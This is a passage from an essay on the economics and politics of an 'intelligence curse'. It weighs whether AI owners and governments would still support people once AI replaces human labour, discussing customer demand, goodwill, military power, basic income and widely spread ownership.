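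Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. If that figure climbed towards the share that oil states get from oil, governments would be losing their financial interest in workers. This seems a better warning sign than the labour share, because it measures that incentive directly. It could still mislead, since a government might raise corporate taxes because voters wanted it to share out the money.

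### Would owners need customers?

People often reply that companies need ordinary people to buy their products. If AI took every job, nobody would have money to spend, and the owners would go bankrupt along with everyone else. On this view, owners would eventually have to support a basic income, if only to keep their customers.

The reply is wrong because it counts giving things away as selling them. Suppose an owner gives someone $100, and that person spends it on bread from the owner's bakery that took $60 worth of flour, energy and machine time to make. The owner has the $100 back but has lost $60 worth of resources. cousin_it (2026) makes the same point with lions in the LessWrong post *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*. Lions would eat all the food anyone brought them, but nobody gets rich by feeding lions, because they give nothing useful in return.

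An individual company can still gain from a basic income that others pay for. If a rival's taxes provided the $100, the baker would make a $40 profit, so bakers might well lobby for such a scheme. But owners as a group would be paying for goods they gave away, so the scheme would depend on somebody wanting people to have the bread.

Today's economy makes the reply seem stronger than it is. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American GDP, as Kulveit and colleagues note, and a sudden collapse in spending would leave shops and factories idle. Owners of bakeries and clothing factories would have reason to prevent that, at least until they could sell up or convert their machines to other uses. Governments also know from past recessions that handing out money can put idle workers and factories back to work. But resources left idle by a recession have no better use, whereas in an AI economy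 short of energy and land they would.

AI companies could buy from each other instead. A power company could sell electricity to a chipmaker, the chipmaker could sell chips to a robot manufacturer, and the robot manufacturer could sell robots to the power company. Each would get something it could use to grow. If the owners wanted anything beyond growth, such as mansions, armies or a base on Mars, the same companies could make it for them. cousin_it compares people in such an economy to animals that offer a factory owner twigs if he doesn't take their water. The owner refuses because the factory can turn the water into goods that other companies will pay more for.

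The comparison assumes that people have only twigs. Someone who owns a field, or shares in the power company, has something that other companies want, and can buy bread with the rent or dividends. Bakers would gain by serving that person, even without kindness or a government programme. So human demand could matter a great deal in an AI economy, but only if it came from people who owned something or received money from those who did.

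### Why owners might support people anyway

The simplest answer to the intelligence curse is that the owners of AI are people. They have children, friends and moral views, and many already give money to strangers who will never do anything for them. So most owners, unlike an AI that gives human welfare no weight, would spare other people unless they had a reason not to.

This answer rests on goodwill, but supporting everyone would not take much of it. Paying eight billion people $5,000 each would cost $40 trillion a year, roughly a third of what the world now produces. In an economy 100 times as large, it would take about a third of 1 per cent. With growth of 30 per cent a year, which some writers expect from advanced AI, the economy would reach that size in about 18 years. But a low cost doesn't give a selfish owner a reason to pay. These figures might also understate the cost, because $5,000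 might not buy enough food if farmers had to compete with machines for land. People would need roughly as much land however large the economy grew, so the competition could continue unless farming changed or industry moved elsewhere.

Competition could also hurt generous owners. cousin_it expects companies with a few humans in charge to behave just like fully automated ones, since any that behaved differently would not survive. That claim seems too strong. Suppose one owner's machines expand by 30 per cent a year and another's by 29 per cent, because the second owner spends the difference on supporting people. After 50 years, the generous owner would still be about two-thirds the size of the selfish one. That would be a serious disadvantage in a war, but in ordinary business a company can survive for a very long time alongside a larger competitor.

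Another answer is that voters and soldiers still have power. Elections decide who writes the tax laws, and every government relies on police officers and soldiers who can refuse to fire on a crowd. This political protection depends on technology. *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), a paper that Drago and Laine cite, gives the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it and dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm armies of ordinary people, and power became less concentrated. Cheap drones might have the same effect as iron. But an army of expensive AI systems that obeyed a few people would be more like bronze, and those people would no longer need the loyalty of human soldiers. Voters could still insist on human control of the army and on rules about whom its machines obey, but they would have a much better chance of succeeding before such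 an army existed.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state paid everyone's income out of taxes on AI, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. A government that wanted to silence critics could threaten to stop their payments. Drago and Laine add that countries might hesitate to tax AI heavily for fear of falling behind others that didn't.

Spreading ownership would avoid some of these problems. If everyone held shares in AI companies, people would receive dividends as a right, without depending on an official's decision to give them money. At a return of 3 per cent, Norway's fund could pay each citizen about $9,000 a year indefinitely. Companies gain by selling to people who own such assets, so this protection is partly economic. But getting the assets to people and stopping anyone from taking them away are political tasks. Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*,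 a history of inequality, which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come from wars, revolutions, collapsing states and plagues, and hardly ever from deliberate political choice.

Drago and Laine prefer to keep people economically useful. They want developers to build AI that helps workers do more instead of replacing them, and to give ordinary people control of their own AI systems. Only this answer would restore the original incentive, because governments and companies would again profit from people's health and skills. But it works only while a person working with an AI produces enough more than the AI alone to cover the person's upkeep. Governments could ban full automation to preserve jobs, but employers would then need people because the law required it, so people's protection would again depend on politics.

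The political answers also apply only within national borders. Norway shares its oil money with Norwegians, and Americans might one day vote themselves a share of American AI profits. Most of the world's people live in countries with no leading AI company to tax. They can't vote in American elections, and if AI did all the work, American companies would no longer need to hire them or buy what they make. Unless they owned shares in those companies or resources the companies wanted, they would depend on the generosity of foreigners.
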